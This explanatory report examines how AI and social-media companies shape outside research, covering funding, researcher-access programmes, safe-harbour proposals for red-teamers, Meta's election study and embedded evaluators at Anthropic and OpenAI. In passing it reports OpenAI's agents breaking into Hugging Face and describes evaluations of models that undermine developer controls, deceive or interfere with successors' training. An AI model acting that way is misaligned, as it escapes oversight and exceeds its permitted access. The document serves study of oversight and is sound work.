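Papers with company funding had a median of 86 citations, compared with 44 for papers with public or nonprofit funding and 10 for papers with no declared funding. Gnewuch and Ruas report that 12% of company-funded papers had a high citation impact, against 4% of those with other funding and 2% of those with none. The medians are a fairer comparison, because the threshold for high impact differed between groups. The percentages match each group's h-index divided by its number of papers. A group has an h-index of 570 if 570 of its papers have at least 570 citations each, so a paper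 needed at least 570 citations to count as high impact in the company-funded group, 893 in the publicly funded group and 380 in the unfunded group.

Even the medians don't show that company money made the papers more influential, because companies may choose researchers who are already well known or subjects that are already popular. Company-funded papers also cite other company-funded work about 2 percentage points more than average, which Gnewuch and Ruas describe as insular. But the tendency to cite their own group was even stronger among papers with public funding and papers with no funding.

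Neither this study nor the Abdallas' count of professors can show whether funding reduces criticism. Most conference papers propose or test a technical method, so their authors have no reason to judge a company. Citations measure attention, and a paper that exposes a flaw can attract many. The finding about ethics papers is more relevant because their authors were more likely to discuss companies' conduct, but it records only who had ties, not what they wrote. A better test would compare how each author assessed companies' products or behaviour before and after receiving money.

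The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich made a similar point in reply to the Princeton article, which had shown that technology companies dominated the sponsorship of leading conferences. He saw no evidence that they controlled the research agenda. He argued that academics, companies and governments all want AI that is more reliable, easier to explain and more secure, so on these subjects companies are funding work that researchers would have chosen anyway. He also suggested that former professors at the companies might be setting the agenda there. He made an exception for research on who gains and loses power when companies deploy AI, where he thought universities had to counterbalance the pursuit of profit.

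### The case for taking the money

Researchers who accept these grants can reply that the questions are important and nobody else is offering to pay for the work. Farrell reports that the Trump administration is eliminating the National Science Foundation's funding for political science, economics and sociology just as OpenAI and Anthropic are promising large sums to social scientists. The 1,000 proposals for OpenAI's mental health grants also show that many people have projects but no money for them. Even SmarterArticles, which sharply criticizes the research call on teenagers, accepts that the questions are good and the field is underfunded.

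Individual researchers have a strong argument for accepting the money. A psychologist who turns down $500,000 from OpenAI may have to abandon her study of lonely teenagers, and an honest study with an awkward sponsor is usually better than none. She can also design the study so that its results could embarrass OpenAI, as the company requested in its call for proposals.

The argument is weaker as a defence of the whole arrangement, because scarce funding also gives the companies more power. When several funders support a subject, a researcher rejected by one can apply to another. If public money disappears, a company starts to decide which studies get done. One researcher's refusal would change little, since OpenAI would have hundreds of other proposals to choose from. Farrell and his co-authors want governments to restore funding for social science in the public interest, which would give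 researchers somewhere else to apply.

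## Researcher-access schemes: studying a company with its permission

AI companies hold much of the evidence about their own products, so they can affect what outsiders study even without funding them. For example, a researcher with ample public funding still depends on OpenAI for full records of how people use ChatGPT.

### What an outsider needs

Suppose a psychologist wants to know whether a chatbot gives dangerous advice to teenagers with eating disorders. She can start by sending it hundreds of messages and recording the replies. Anyone can do that as long as the company keeps their account open.

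A realistic test of a model would include requests for dangerous advice and attempts to get round its safeguards, and companies' usage policies generally forbid both. A researcher therefore needs permission to break the rules, or at least some confidence that the company will not punish her for doing so.

If a chatbot refuses to answer, a researcher may want to know why. The model itself may have declined, a separate filter may have caught her message, or the app may have cut off the reply. To tell these apart, she needs a version with some safeguards switched off, or a view of the model's internal calculations. She also needs the model to stay the same throughout her study, but the company can update it at any time.

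Her test still wouldn't show how often real teenagers receive such advice. For that she would need records of real conversations, which are private, unlike many social media posts. Volunteers could share their conversations, but teenagers who volunteer may differ from those who don't.

With a closed model such as ChatGPT, only the company can switch off safeguards, keep a version unchanged, open its records or waive its own rules. Researchers depend less on the company if a model is open-weight, because they can download it and run it on their own computers. Ai2's *Who gets to understand AI* (2026) describes how Ai2, a nonprofit research institute, also releases its models' training data and code, along with copies saved during training. Outsiders can use these to study how a model acquired a trait. But the psychologist's question is about the model that teenagers use, which isn't Ai2's.

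### OpenAI's Researcher Access Program

According to OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program FAQ*, applicants for API credits must belong to a university or other research organisation, or to a nonprofit that does research, so a freelance journalist could not apply. Applicants describe their research question and how they would use OpenAI's products, so OpenAI learns what they want to find out before it decides whether to help. It checks that applicants and their institutions are genuine, then decides whether each project fits the programme's priorities.

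OpenAI reviews applications every three months, and successful applicants usually receive their credits four to six weeks after a review ends. A researcher who applies just after the March review could wait four and a half months for credits, by which time OpenAI may have replaced the model she meant to test.

OpenAI tells applicants in its *Sharing & publication policy* that it will contact them only if they succeed, but promises in its FAQ to email them after every review. The FAQ is probably the better guide, because the policy still contains suggested wording for authors who write with GPT-3, a model from 2020. OpenAI does not promise on either page to explain a rejection.

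Successful applicants can spend the credits on any of OpenAI's publicly available models, under its usual rules. The public terms don't include access to internal records or to models without safeguards. Researchers can't take their credits with them if they move to another university, and they have to apply again if they need more. OpenAI suggests that they describe their progress when they reapply. A researcher who has found something embarrassing may therefore be telling OpenAI about it before she knows whether she will get the credits to finish.

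The terms for publication are more generous. OpenAI welcomes papers about its API, and its policy does not require authors to seek approval, though it asks them to report safety and security problems immediately. If a paper concerns security or misuse, OpenAI may take "appropriate actions to protect our users", which probably means fixing the flaw but could also mean blocking the method that exposed it.

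The programme makes research cheaper but mostly pays for tests that any customer could already run. The savings matter most to junior researchers and those with little money, whom OpenAI particularly encourages to apply.

OpenAI's newer scheme, ChatGPT for Academic Researchers, is much larger. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI opens new ChatGPT for Academic Researchers program to 100,000 scientists* (2026) describes it as part of a $250 million initiative to support science. By August 2026, OpenAI was reviewing more than 13,000 applications for up to 65,000 places and had started a waiting list, according to the University of Oklahoma's *ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* (2026). The scheme helps scientists with their own subjects, so few are likely to use it to examine OpenAI. OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* tells participants that the company may use data from their accounts to study how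 ChatGPT is used.

### Researchers' complaints in 2024

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) compared the policies of seven AI companies at the start of 2024. The survey is now out of date, but it is the fullest account of what researchers feared when they tested models without a company's permission.

| Company | Access scheme for researchers | Legal protection for testers | Appeal after a suspension |
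|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | Security research and some academic safety research | Yes |
| Meta | Yes, through downloadable models | Security research only, at Meta's discretion | None found |
| Anthropic | Limited early access | Security research only, at Anthropic's discretion | None found |
| Cohere | Reported inconsistently | None, but it allowed attacks on its models if testers reported the results | None found |
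| Google | None | None | None found |
| Inflection | None | None | Yes |
| Midjourney | None | None | Yes |

The researchers knew of people whose accounts had been suspended by OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney during public-interest research. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, had suspended the most. It repeatedly suspended the account of the artist Reid Southen, a co-author of the survey, without warning or explanation. Southen and the AI critic Gary Marcus had shown that Midjourney had what they called a "visual plagiarism problem". The lost subscriptions could cost hundreds of dollars, and blocks on email addresses and credit cards made it hard to open a new account. Midjourney warned in its terms that if users deliberately infringed copyright and this cost the company money, "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You".

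Fear of suspension could also change research that no company had tried to stop. Longpre and colleagues describe researchers who waited to see what happened to others, chose milder tests, or shared sensitive findings only with close contacts. They emailed OpenAI to ask which research its usage policy allowed and received no reply.

They also reported a "strong impression" that knowing OpenAI's employees helped people get into its programmes, and that applicants without connections might hear nothing. The evidence for this serious charge is thin. The researchers based it on informal conversations among themselves and with colleagues, and did not compare acceptance rates for applicants with and without connections. They acknowledge that companies may have had too few staff to read the applications.

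Their sample also left out people whom the rules had deterred from testing models at all, so it could understate the fear. But they found that OpenAI's enforcement was often lax, and they cite dozens of papers on ways to defeat models' safeguards. The rules did not stop this kind of research, although they may have kept some people from doing it and steered others towards safer subjects.

### A safe harbour for testers

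Longpre and colleagues proposed a safe harbour, a company's promise not to sue or suspend researchers who test its product in good faith and within set rules. They made these two separate commitments because a company can suspend a researcher's account without suing her.

Under the legal commitment, a company would not sue researchers under American laws against hacking and bypassing copyright protections. It would also waive any terms of use that forbade the tests. In return, researchers would report flaws promptly, usually keep the details confidential for up to 90 days, and avoid harming users or collecting their data. The company could not be the sole judge of whether researchers had acted in good faith. Anthropic and Meta had both reserved that power, so either could have decided after an embarrassing paper that its author had acted in bad faith.

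Under the technical commitment, a company would make reasonable efforts not to penalise accounts that researchers used in good faith, and would restore any it had wrongly suspended. It would also promise not to limit research because the results might be against the company's interests. Longpre and colleagues suggested two ways to tell researchers from attackers. Universities or a public body could vouch for researchers in advance and take responsibility for any misuse. Or researchers could register their plans, and an independent reviewer could check a suspended account against the plan, perhaps within 30 days.

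One objection is that attackers would claim to be researchers. Longpre and colleagues reply that protection would depend on what someone had done, so anyone who broke the law or the disclosure rules would lose it. This works better for lawsuits than for account suspensions, because a court can examine someone's conduct a year later, but a company that sees a user extracting dangerous instructions has to decide at once whether to stop it. Approving researchers in advance would help with that, but Longpre and colleagues recognise that it would bring back the original problem if companies left critical organisations off the list of trusted partners. They also say the trade-off between wider access and misuse needs more evidence.

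A safe harbour protects researchers from punishment but does not give them access to the company's records. The psychologist could ask her dangerous questions without worrying about losing her account, but she still could not find out how often teenagers ask them.

In late January 2024, before the proposal was published, OpenAI responded to an early draft by extending its legal protection to academic research on model safety, although it was unclear exactly which activities this covered.

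The 2026 terms of the Researcher Access Program still fall short of the technical commitment. OpenAI judges applications and any appeals against suspension. The programme's public pages contain no promise to allow research that might harm the company's interests. OpenAI also invites outsiders to evaluate its models or review its methods, and its *Strengthening safety with external testing* discusses the separate confidentiality and publication terms for this work.

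Adan and colleagues wrote in 2026 that people who probe models still risk losing access or facing legal threats. They cited the 2024 proposal as their source, so their statement shows that the worry has lasted but adds no new evidence of suspensions.

### Social Science One

Social media researchers have already moved from open access to access by arrangement. In the mid-2010s, most platforms let them collect large amounts of data through programming interfaces. The platforms restricted this after the Cambridge Analytica scandal of 2018, in which a political consultancy had obtained data on millions of Facebook users. Facebook then agreed to share data with selected academics through a programme called Social Science One.

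Bak-Coleman and colleagues report that researchers waited almost two years for the data and had produced several papers before anyone discovered that it was missing nearly half of the users with identified political leanings. The researchers could not have caught the error by comparing Facebook's figures with another source, because none existed. Nothing suggests that Facebook intended the delay or the omission. But a company loses little when outside research on its product is slow or wrong, so it has less reason than the researchers to check the data carefully.

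### The 2020 election study

In 2020 Facebook, which renamed itself Meta the following year, agreed to a more ambitious study of how Facebook and Instagram affected that year's US election. Talia Stroud of the University of Texas and Joshua Tucker of New York University led the academics and chose 15 others to join them (Iyer, 2023, *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*). They planned 17 papers with Meta's researchers.

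The team could do experiments that outsiders could not have done alone. In one, some users saw the newest posts first for three months instead of a feed chosen by Facebook's algorithm. Another, with more than 35,000 participants, tested what happened when some of them left Facebook or Instagram for the six weeks before the election. The newest-first feed greatly reduced the time people spent on Facebook. It also raised the share of posts from untrustworthy sources by more than two-thirds and cut the share of uncivil posts by almost half, but users did not become measurably more or less politically polarised.

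Michael Wagner of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, the project's official observer, attended 350 online meetings and carried out 41 interviews. He judged the research rigorous and trustworthy but did not think others should copy the arrangement, which he called "independence by permission". He explained this judgment in an interview with Hendrix (2023), *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*.

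Much of the academics' independence was real. They took no money from Meta and had the final say over methods, interpretation and wording. Some had criticised Meta for years. Under the rules, Meta's executives could not see the results until a few weeks before publication. When Meta wanted to release a statement by Nick Clegg, its president of global affairs, before the first papers came out, the academics objected and Meta waited. Meta's *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) said the academics had "full operational and intellectual independence throughout".

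But Meta paid for the study itself and could refuse a request on privacy or legal grounds. Bak-Coleman and colleagues add that Meta had to approve every experimental design. Meta also limited the team to scholars already connected with Social Science One, and Wagner noted that one could argue it had vetted them in advance. The academics never held the raw data on individual users. They checked code and watched Meta's researchers run analyses on a shared screen.

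One team wanted to know which users followed one another, because this helps explain how posts spread. Meta refused to provide the data for individuals. After the journal *Science* accepted the team's paper, one of the academics regretted not having this data, and a Meta researcher replied that they could have used network data after all. Another paper in the project was using a different kind of network data. This may have been a misunderstanding, but former employees had told Wagner that Meta's researchers would answer a precise question truthfully and were unlikely to volunteer more. Outsiders who don't know what data a company holds can't always ask a precise question.

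Meta also influenced the order of the papers. Its researchers recommended finishing the experiments first, which they had told Wagner were the least likely to show large effects. University of Wisconsin-Madison's *Does social media polarize voters?* quotes his observation that someone could read this as an attempt to make the first headlines reassuring. The early headlines did mostly suit Meta, but the experiments were also the quickest to analyse and the easiest to publish in leading journals, and the academics agreed to the order.

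To refuse Meta's money, the academics also needed another source of funding. They used their universities' resources to hire research assistants and a public relations firm. Wagner pointed out that researchers in many other countries could not have done this, so a rule against accepting payment could exclude them from similar projects.

### The 63 temporary changes

Around the start of November 2020, while the experiments were running, Meta introduced 63 emergency changes to Facebook's news feed to make untrustworthy election news less visible. Meta called them "break glass" measures. Bagchi, Grabowicz and their colleagues estimated that the new algorithm cut users' views of misinformation by at least 24%, according to University College Dublin. Facebook returned to its earlier practice in March 2021.

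The changes mattered because they altered Facebook's usual algorithm, which the experiment compared with the newest-first feed, for part of the experiment. As a rough calculation, suppose they cut untrustworthy posts in the algorithmic feed by 24% throughout the experiment and did not affect the newest-first feed. An increase of two-thirds over the emergency feed would then be an increase of only about 27% over the usual one. The real correction could be quite different, because the changes covered only part of the period and the 24% comes from a separate analysis. But the changes probably made Facebook's algorithm look better at limiting untrustworthy posts than it normally was.

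Five social scientists raised the problem in a letter in *Science* in September 2024, more than a year after the study appeared (Jackson 2024, *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures*). The journal published an editorial alongside the letter. According to a Wall Street Journal report reposted in Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*, the editors wanted to add a more prominent warning than a critical letter usually provides.

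Courthouse News reports that, according to Wagner, Facebook had said publicly that it had changed its algorithm, but the researchers had not discussed this widely. Meta also says it was forthcoming. Bak-Coleman and colleagues therefore go too far in calling the changes secret. Still, the published study did not take the changes into account, so readers could not judge how much they mattered. The project had registered its plans in advance, shared its methods and let an observer watch hundreds of meetings, but these steps did not make up for Meta running the product while the academics were trying to measure it.

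The choice of statistical standards is a subtler problem. People who left Facebook before the election were an estimated 2.6% less likely to vote for Donald Trump. If leaving had no effect, chance would produce a result at least this large about 1.5% of the time, which is below the usual 5% limit. But the researchers tested many outcomes at once, which makes flukes more likely. After they corrected for this, the figure rose to 7.6% and they did not count the result as significant.

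The correction was reasonable. Bak-Coleman and colleagues object that Meta used a looser limit of 10% in its own research on whether Facebook improved users' well-being. A reader of both sets of papers would therefore find it easier to believe in Facebook's benefits than in its political effects. This double standard is between Meta's research and the joint project, so it is not evidence that the academics chose their test to protect Meta.

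### The academics' defence

The academics' conclusions were more modest than Meta's. In *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, Stroud and Tucker said the algorithm strongly shaped what people saw, but changing it for a few months was unlikely to change people's political attitudes. They did not know why, though the experiments might have been too short or the platforms might have had their effects years earlier. Clegg claimed the papers added to evidence that Meta's platforms alone do not cause harmful polarisation. *Science* objected to this interpretation, and Wagner agreed.

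Two members of the team, González-Bailón and Lazer, later defended the project against a different criticism in *Scientific standards suffer from misrepresenting past work* (2025). They accepted that companies have too much power over access to data, but strongly rejected the charges that researchers had let industry partners control how they coded their variables and that the research was part of an effort to absolve platforms of responsibility.

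A rejoinder, *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer*, repeated the charge of industry control. It argued that findings that rely on a platform's own categories are hard for others to reproduce, and that reviewers cannot judge the work properly if authors do not disclose this reliance. It also complained that none of the original papers explicitly mentioned the emergency changes.

Both sides have a point about the variables. According to Iyer's account of the papers, the team used Meta's software to estimate whether each user was liberal or conservative. In a study of political news led by González-Bailón, the software gave users a score from 0 to 1, and the team classed those at 0.35 or below as liberal and those at 0.65 or above as conservative. The academics could choose the cut-offs and decide what to do with the results, but they had to accept the scores, which an outsider without Meta's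 data cannot recalculate. They therefore depended on Meta, although this doesn't show that Meta adjusted any score to get a better result.

That study found that liberals and conservatives on Facebook saw largely different political news, and that the separation was greater in what users saw and engaged with than in what they could have seen. Most sources of misinformation were more popular with conservatives. Meta had little to gain from these findings, which also count against the idea that the project existed to clear its name.

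### How access shapes the questions

Meta's control probably mattered most because it prevented some studies from being done. The team could test existing features by removing them, but Meta would not let it design new ones. Meta was also reluctant to share the text of posts, which researchers wanted for studies of hateful language. Privacy was a good reason for caution, especially after Cambridge Analytica. But each refusal kept researchers from studying a question, and readers of the published papers would not know that they had wanted to.

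Suppose ten equally good studies of a product are possible, and four of them would find harm. If researchers did all ten, 40% would report harm. If the company provides data for only six, including one of those four, the share falls to 17%. Every published result is still correct, and the company has not interfered with any of them. This could happen even if the company didn't know which studies would find harm, because its lawyers are likely to be most cautious about the most sensitive data.

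In a more recent project, Meta agreed to share data about teenage users with four research teams through the Center for Open Science, a nonprofit that promotes transparency in research, but the teams may not request the particular content that the teenagers saw. Meta's internal research had found that content related to eating disorders made up 10.5% of what teenagers with body-image problems saw, compared with 3.3% for other teenagers. The teams can study how long teenagers spend on the platform, but they cannot check this finding. If they find that time spent does little harm, people may wrongly conclude that the content does little harm too.

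Ordinary data agreements can have a similar effect. Platforms typically require researchers to delete any post the platform has removed. This protects privacy but leaves too few of the worst posts in the researchers' data. Researchers could collect public posts themselves, but those who also depend on official access may fear losing it if they publish the results.

Collaboration still has value despite these limits. Wagner thought the academics in the election study could not have written their papers any other way, and they learned a great deal about how Meta stores and organises its data. The danger is that people will treat permitted studies as representative of the whole subject. These studies have larger samples and more impressive experiments, so leading journals may prefer them. UC Irvine's *Nearly one-third of social media research has undisclosed ties to industry* (2026) reports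 that studies with industry ties were more likely to concentrate on particular topics.

Researchers can sometimes run experiments on a platform without the company's cooperation. *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media* (2025), from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, introduces a commentary by Tucker and Jenny Allen on a study that reordered people's feeds according to how much hostility posts showed towards the other political side. The reordering changed how people felt about their opponents. Meta had ruled out this sort of new design in 2020. The study suggests that the reassuring results of the earlier experiments depended partly on which changes Meta let the academics test, though it does not overturn those results because it differed from the earlier experiments in several ways.

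People who study AI can question a model directly and see its answers, whereas researchers outside Facebook could rarely test its algorithm. AI researchers largely lose this advantage when they study what AI does to its users. OpenAI's credits would let a psychologist ask ChatGPT a thousand questions about loneliness, but they would not show her what happened to teenagers who talked to it every night for a year. If OpenAI gave her records of those conversations, she would also need to know how the company had changed ChatGPT during that year.

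## Outside evaluators working inside AI companies

A researcher who wanted to find out how ChatGPT had changed during a study would need records that OpenAI does not share. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began to open some records of this kind to embedded evaluators, who work in a company's offices with some of the access its employees have. The companies chose these evaluators, and there are only a few of them, but they can examine how a company trains, tests and monitors its models, including unreleased ones.

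### Why evaluators wanted to work inside

After OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, Apollo Research used the incident to support its case for giving outside evaluators deeper access. The problem arose much earlier in development than the final model, so outsiders who tested only that model could not have caught it. Apollo adds that a model in internal use could interfere with the training of its successor, which outsiders would then test without knowing about the interference.

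Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in September 2026 that every leading AI company give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". Under the proposal, which Gyges quotes, evaluators would check that a company was keeping its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trained its models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks, and committed Anthropic to the plan without waiting for its competitors. On 12 September, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also promised employee-like access.

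Both companies also made a vaguer promise in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose signatories agreed to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, notes that in November OpenAI presented its new programme as fulfilling the Accord and did not mention Altman's more specific pledge.

### What the companies granted

According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, Anthropic supplied METR's team with company equipment and workspace. Anthropic said the team could use its internal tools almost as freely as its own risk assessment staff could. METR publishes its own conclusions, and Anthropic cannot veto them but can require some redactions. Anthropic also works with SecureBio, which studies biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture, but gives them less access and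 more limited rights to publish. Anthropic says evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially.

OpenAI gave four organisations separate tasks. Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months examining whether models try to undermine their developers' controls. They will study whether training encourages this, whether tests can provoke it, whether it has happened during OpenAI's internal use, and whether a model's reasoning would reveal it. METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour. OpenAI chose the run, and METR decides what to look for in it.

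Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the tests OpenAI uses to detect deception and manipulation by its models. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help OpenAI monitor and debug its training. Mowshowitz thinks this looks like contract work, and that seems fair because OpenAI names its own researchers as the main audience. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The reported refusal suggests that Goodfire is hard to influence with money, but it is still awkward for an independent assessor to work for a company that wanted to buy it.

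| | Anthropic, October 2026 | OpenAI, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who was admitted | Six METR staff, and other evaluators on narrower terms | Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| Length | Ongoing | Four months for Apollo, six weeks for Transluce |
| Scope | Assessments of risk from Anthropic's models | A set task for each organisation |
| Access | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk team | Selected models, records and tests |
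| Pay | METR takes no money but uses free tokens | Transluce takes no money; OpenAI covers its computing |
| Redactions | Anthropic can require them but has no veto | OpenAI can ask for them; Transluce may not publish results on unreleased models |
| Delays | METR published its first large study a week after the work ended | OpenAI sees Transluce's report in advance, and its rules include disclosure periods before publication |
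| Ending | Anthropic can withdraw access | The pilots expire, and OpenAI decides whether to offer more |

The difference in length may matter as much as the rules on publication. If OpenAI were unhappy with an assessor, it could let the pilot end and not offer another. Transluce and OpenAI plan a fuller assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details, so Transluce may be negotiating the terms of that assessment while it writes its first report.

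### What evaluators at OpenAI may see and repeat

Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI approves each member of Transluce's team and can screen them for security, confidentiality or conflict-of-interest problems. The team may use a handful of models and read their raw chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Transluce can ask for more access, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions. Readers of the 2020 election study had no list of the studies Meta had ruled out.

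The rule on unreleased models is harder to defend. Transluce will study at least one but is not allowed to publish any results about it, even though the danger from models used only inside the company is one of the main reasons for having embedded evaluators. If Transluce found that an unreleased model deceived people unusually often, the public would not learn this from its report. OpenAI would know, and so would the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, because the committee will receive the full report. Transluce can also take disputes to the committee. Transluce calls the committee independent, but it is part of the foundation's board.

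Apollo can publish what OpenAI employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, an engineer might mention that a monitoring system was off for a week. Apollo can report this if it finds the gap in the system's records. If it has no access to those records, it must ask OpenAI for confirmation. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can tell readers so and explain how this limits its conclusions, but it cannot tell them that the monitor was off. The rule sensibly guards against employees' mistakes, but it also lets OpenAI keep some true statements out of the report.

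Apollo's staff can speak freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If any other employee contacts them, Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantial. An engineer with doubts about a safety test might well keep quiet under these rules. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees at all (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). She argued that employees help evaluators because "they tell you what you're missing." None of the four organisations can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

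OpenAI replied that this kind of assessment had no standards yet, and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. It said assessors could ask to speak to employees not on the approved list.

Apollo has complained as well. In early December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* reported that Apollo considered its access too narrow for a credible embedded assessment. Alex Meinke, its head of research, said OpenAI had treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". OpenAI had planned the assessment in two stages, so the scope may still widen. Apollo complained publicly during the pilot, so being admitted has not silenced it. But an evaluator that complains about its access is asking for something it wants, so a report that criticised OpenAI's models or conduct would be stronger evidence of independence.

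### METR's study of research at Anthropic

METR's report of 5 November 2026 is about how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. If each model helps build the next, progress could become too fast for people outside the company, and perhaps inside it, to keep checking whether the models are safe.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, or about 28 weeks of one person's work. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens, the units of text by which companies measure and sell the use of their models. METR used them mostly to analyse data.

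The study began two months before Anthropic announced METR's employee-like access, so it only partly tests the new terms. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the access exceeded METR's expectations, although Anthropic could refuse individual requests. METR saw test scores for unreleased models but did not ask to try the models and was not given the chance.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This conclusion covers only well-specified tasks, those with clear criteria for success. METR based it partly on how fast scores had risen before and after October 2025 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score.

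| Basis of the estimate | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of the index | 1.9 times (1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it |

If the index had been rising by 10 points a year, the main estimate would mean it was now rising by 19. The range beside that estimate covers only uncertainty in each model's score, not doubts about the method, and METR said most of the other methods fitted the data about equally well. The lower figure for all developers might mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. METR's team was not unanimous on the overall judgement, which also drew on non-public evidence.

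METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. If progress has doubled and the causes simply add together, then without AI's help Anthropic would be improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as before. METR was confident that faster growth in computing was not the explanation. One researcher at Anthropic thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

Anthropic's employees gave a much higher figure for their own work. In informal Slack polls, they estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Brinsa points out that an experiment someone sets up in an afternoon may still have to wait for a training run, and that ten quick experiments may produce nothing useful.

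AP (2026), citing "an independent monitoring group", reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. That summary is easier to remember than METR's claim about well-specified tasks, and it presents METR's independence as settled.

The finding was alarming, but Anthropic had little reason to suppress it. Amodei had already warned in September that AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI, and had called on the industry to slow down. METR's conclusion supported that position and may also have impressed investors. The finding's publication is therefore weak evidence that METR would publish, or Anthropic would tolerate, a conclusion the company disliked.

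### The missing evidence

For this study, Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. METR said it could not discuss the majority of its most informative evidence, including key intermediate measures, estimates of progress in Anthropic's algorithms, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises METR as having observed no bottlenecks that would stop progress from accelerating further. This gives readers a conclusion on one of the most important questions in the report, but not the details needed to check it.

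METR's right to describe the gaps gives readers some protection. Suppose evaluators have ten pieces of evidence, six pointing to a high risk and four to a low one. If the company removes five of the six, readers will see one against four and may conclude that the risk is low. Nothing suggests that Anthropic redacted METR's evidence in this way. If it had, METR could still have stated its conclusion and told readers that it depended on missing evidence. Readers would still have to trust METR's judgement, and METR acknowledged that they had to trust it more than was ideal.

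Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers. This is a serious argument, because if rapid progress is dangerous, publishing instructions for it could spread the danger. The same information is also worth a lot of money, so safety and commercial secrecy would often justify the same redaction, and outsiders cannot tell which reason decided a particular case. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder who oversees Anthropic's policy on scaling up its models safely, admitted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

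Anthropic also narrowed the study without redacting anything. METR had planned to check how the company divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. Anthropic dropped this check midway through the study, before METR had reached a conclusion. METR disclosed the change, but readers still do not know whether Anthropic's use of computing power matches its public emphasis on safety.

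On 27 November the UK House of Commons' Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wrote to Anthropic to ask on what basis it had redacted the report. Pip White, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December. White (2026) broadly agreed with METR's conclusions but refused to give the committee the unredacted report or the omitted information, again citing commercial sensitivity and the risk of accelerating other developers. White accepted that the refusal "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called this a trade-off that Anthropic continued to assess.

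The danger of helping competitors is a better reason to keep information off the internet than to keep it from a few legislators, but White did not offer to let them read the report in private. Every extra reader adds some risk of a leak, and politicians would need expert help to judge METR's analysis. A second technical team with the same access could check it more thoroughly. OpenAI's agreement with Transluce goes a little further than Anthropic did with Parliament, because a committee separate from the company's managers will see everything, though the committee is still part of OpenAI's structure.

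### Criticism that depended on access

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are better evidence that an evaluator can criticise its host. Anthropic argues in these reports that its models do not pose too great a danger. METR's *Updates* lists five such reviews between October 2025 and November 2026.

The May 2026 review concerned the part of Anthropic's February report on automated research. Anthropic had argued that Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, posed a very low risk of causing catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. METR wrote, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion."

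Anthropic relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR said the sample was too small and the questions too coarse to reveal much about the overall risk, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR also said Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could do all the work itself, which METR went on to study that autumn.

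METR criticised Anthropic's argument but still agreed with its conclusion that the risk was very low, partly because of METR's own tests of the model and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any important field. Such criticism is valuable because a company that relies on weak arguments may reach the wrong conclusion next time, but it is easier for a company to accept than a finding that its model is dangerous.

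METR expected Anthropic to revise the report, so it wrote an updated review that accounted for the planned changes. It published both versions of the review and recommended the original to readers. This gave Anthropic a chance to improve its report and still let readers see what had been wrong with it.

Anthropic's February report relied heavily on non-public evidence, including internal tests and the staff survey. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* explains that METR did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave this evidence out.

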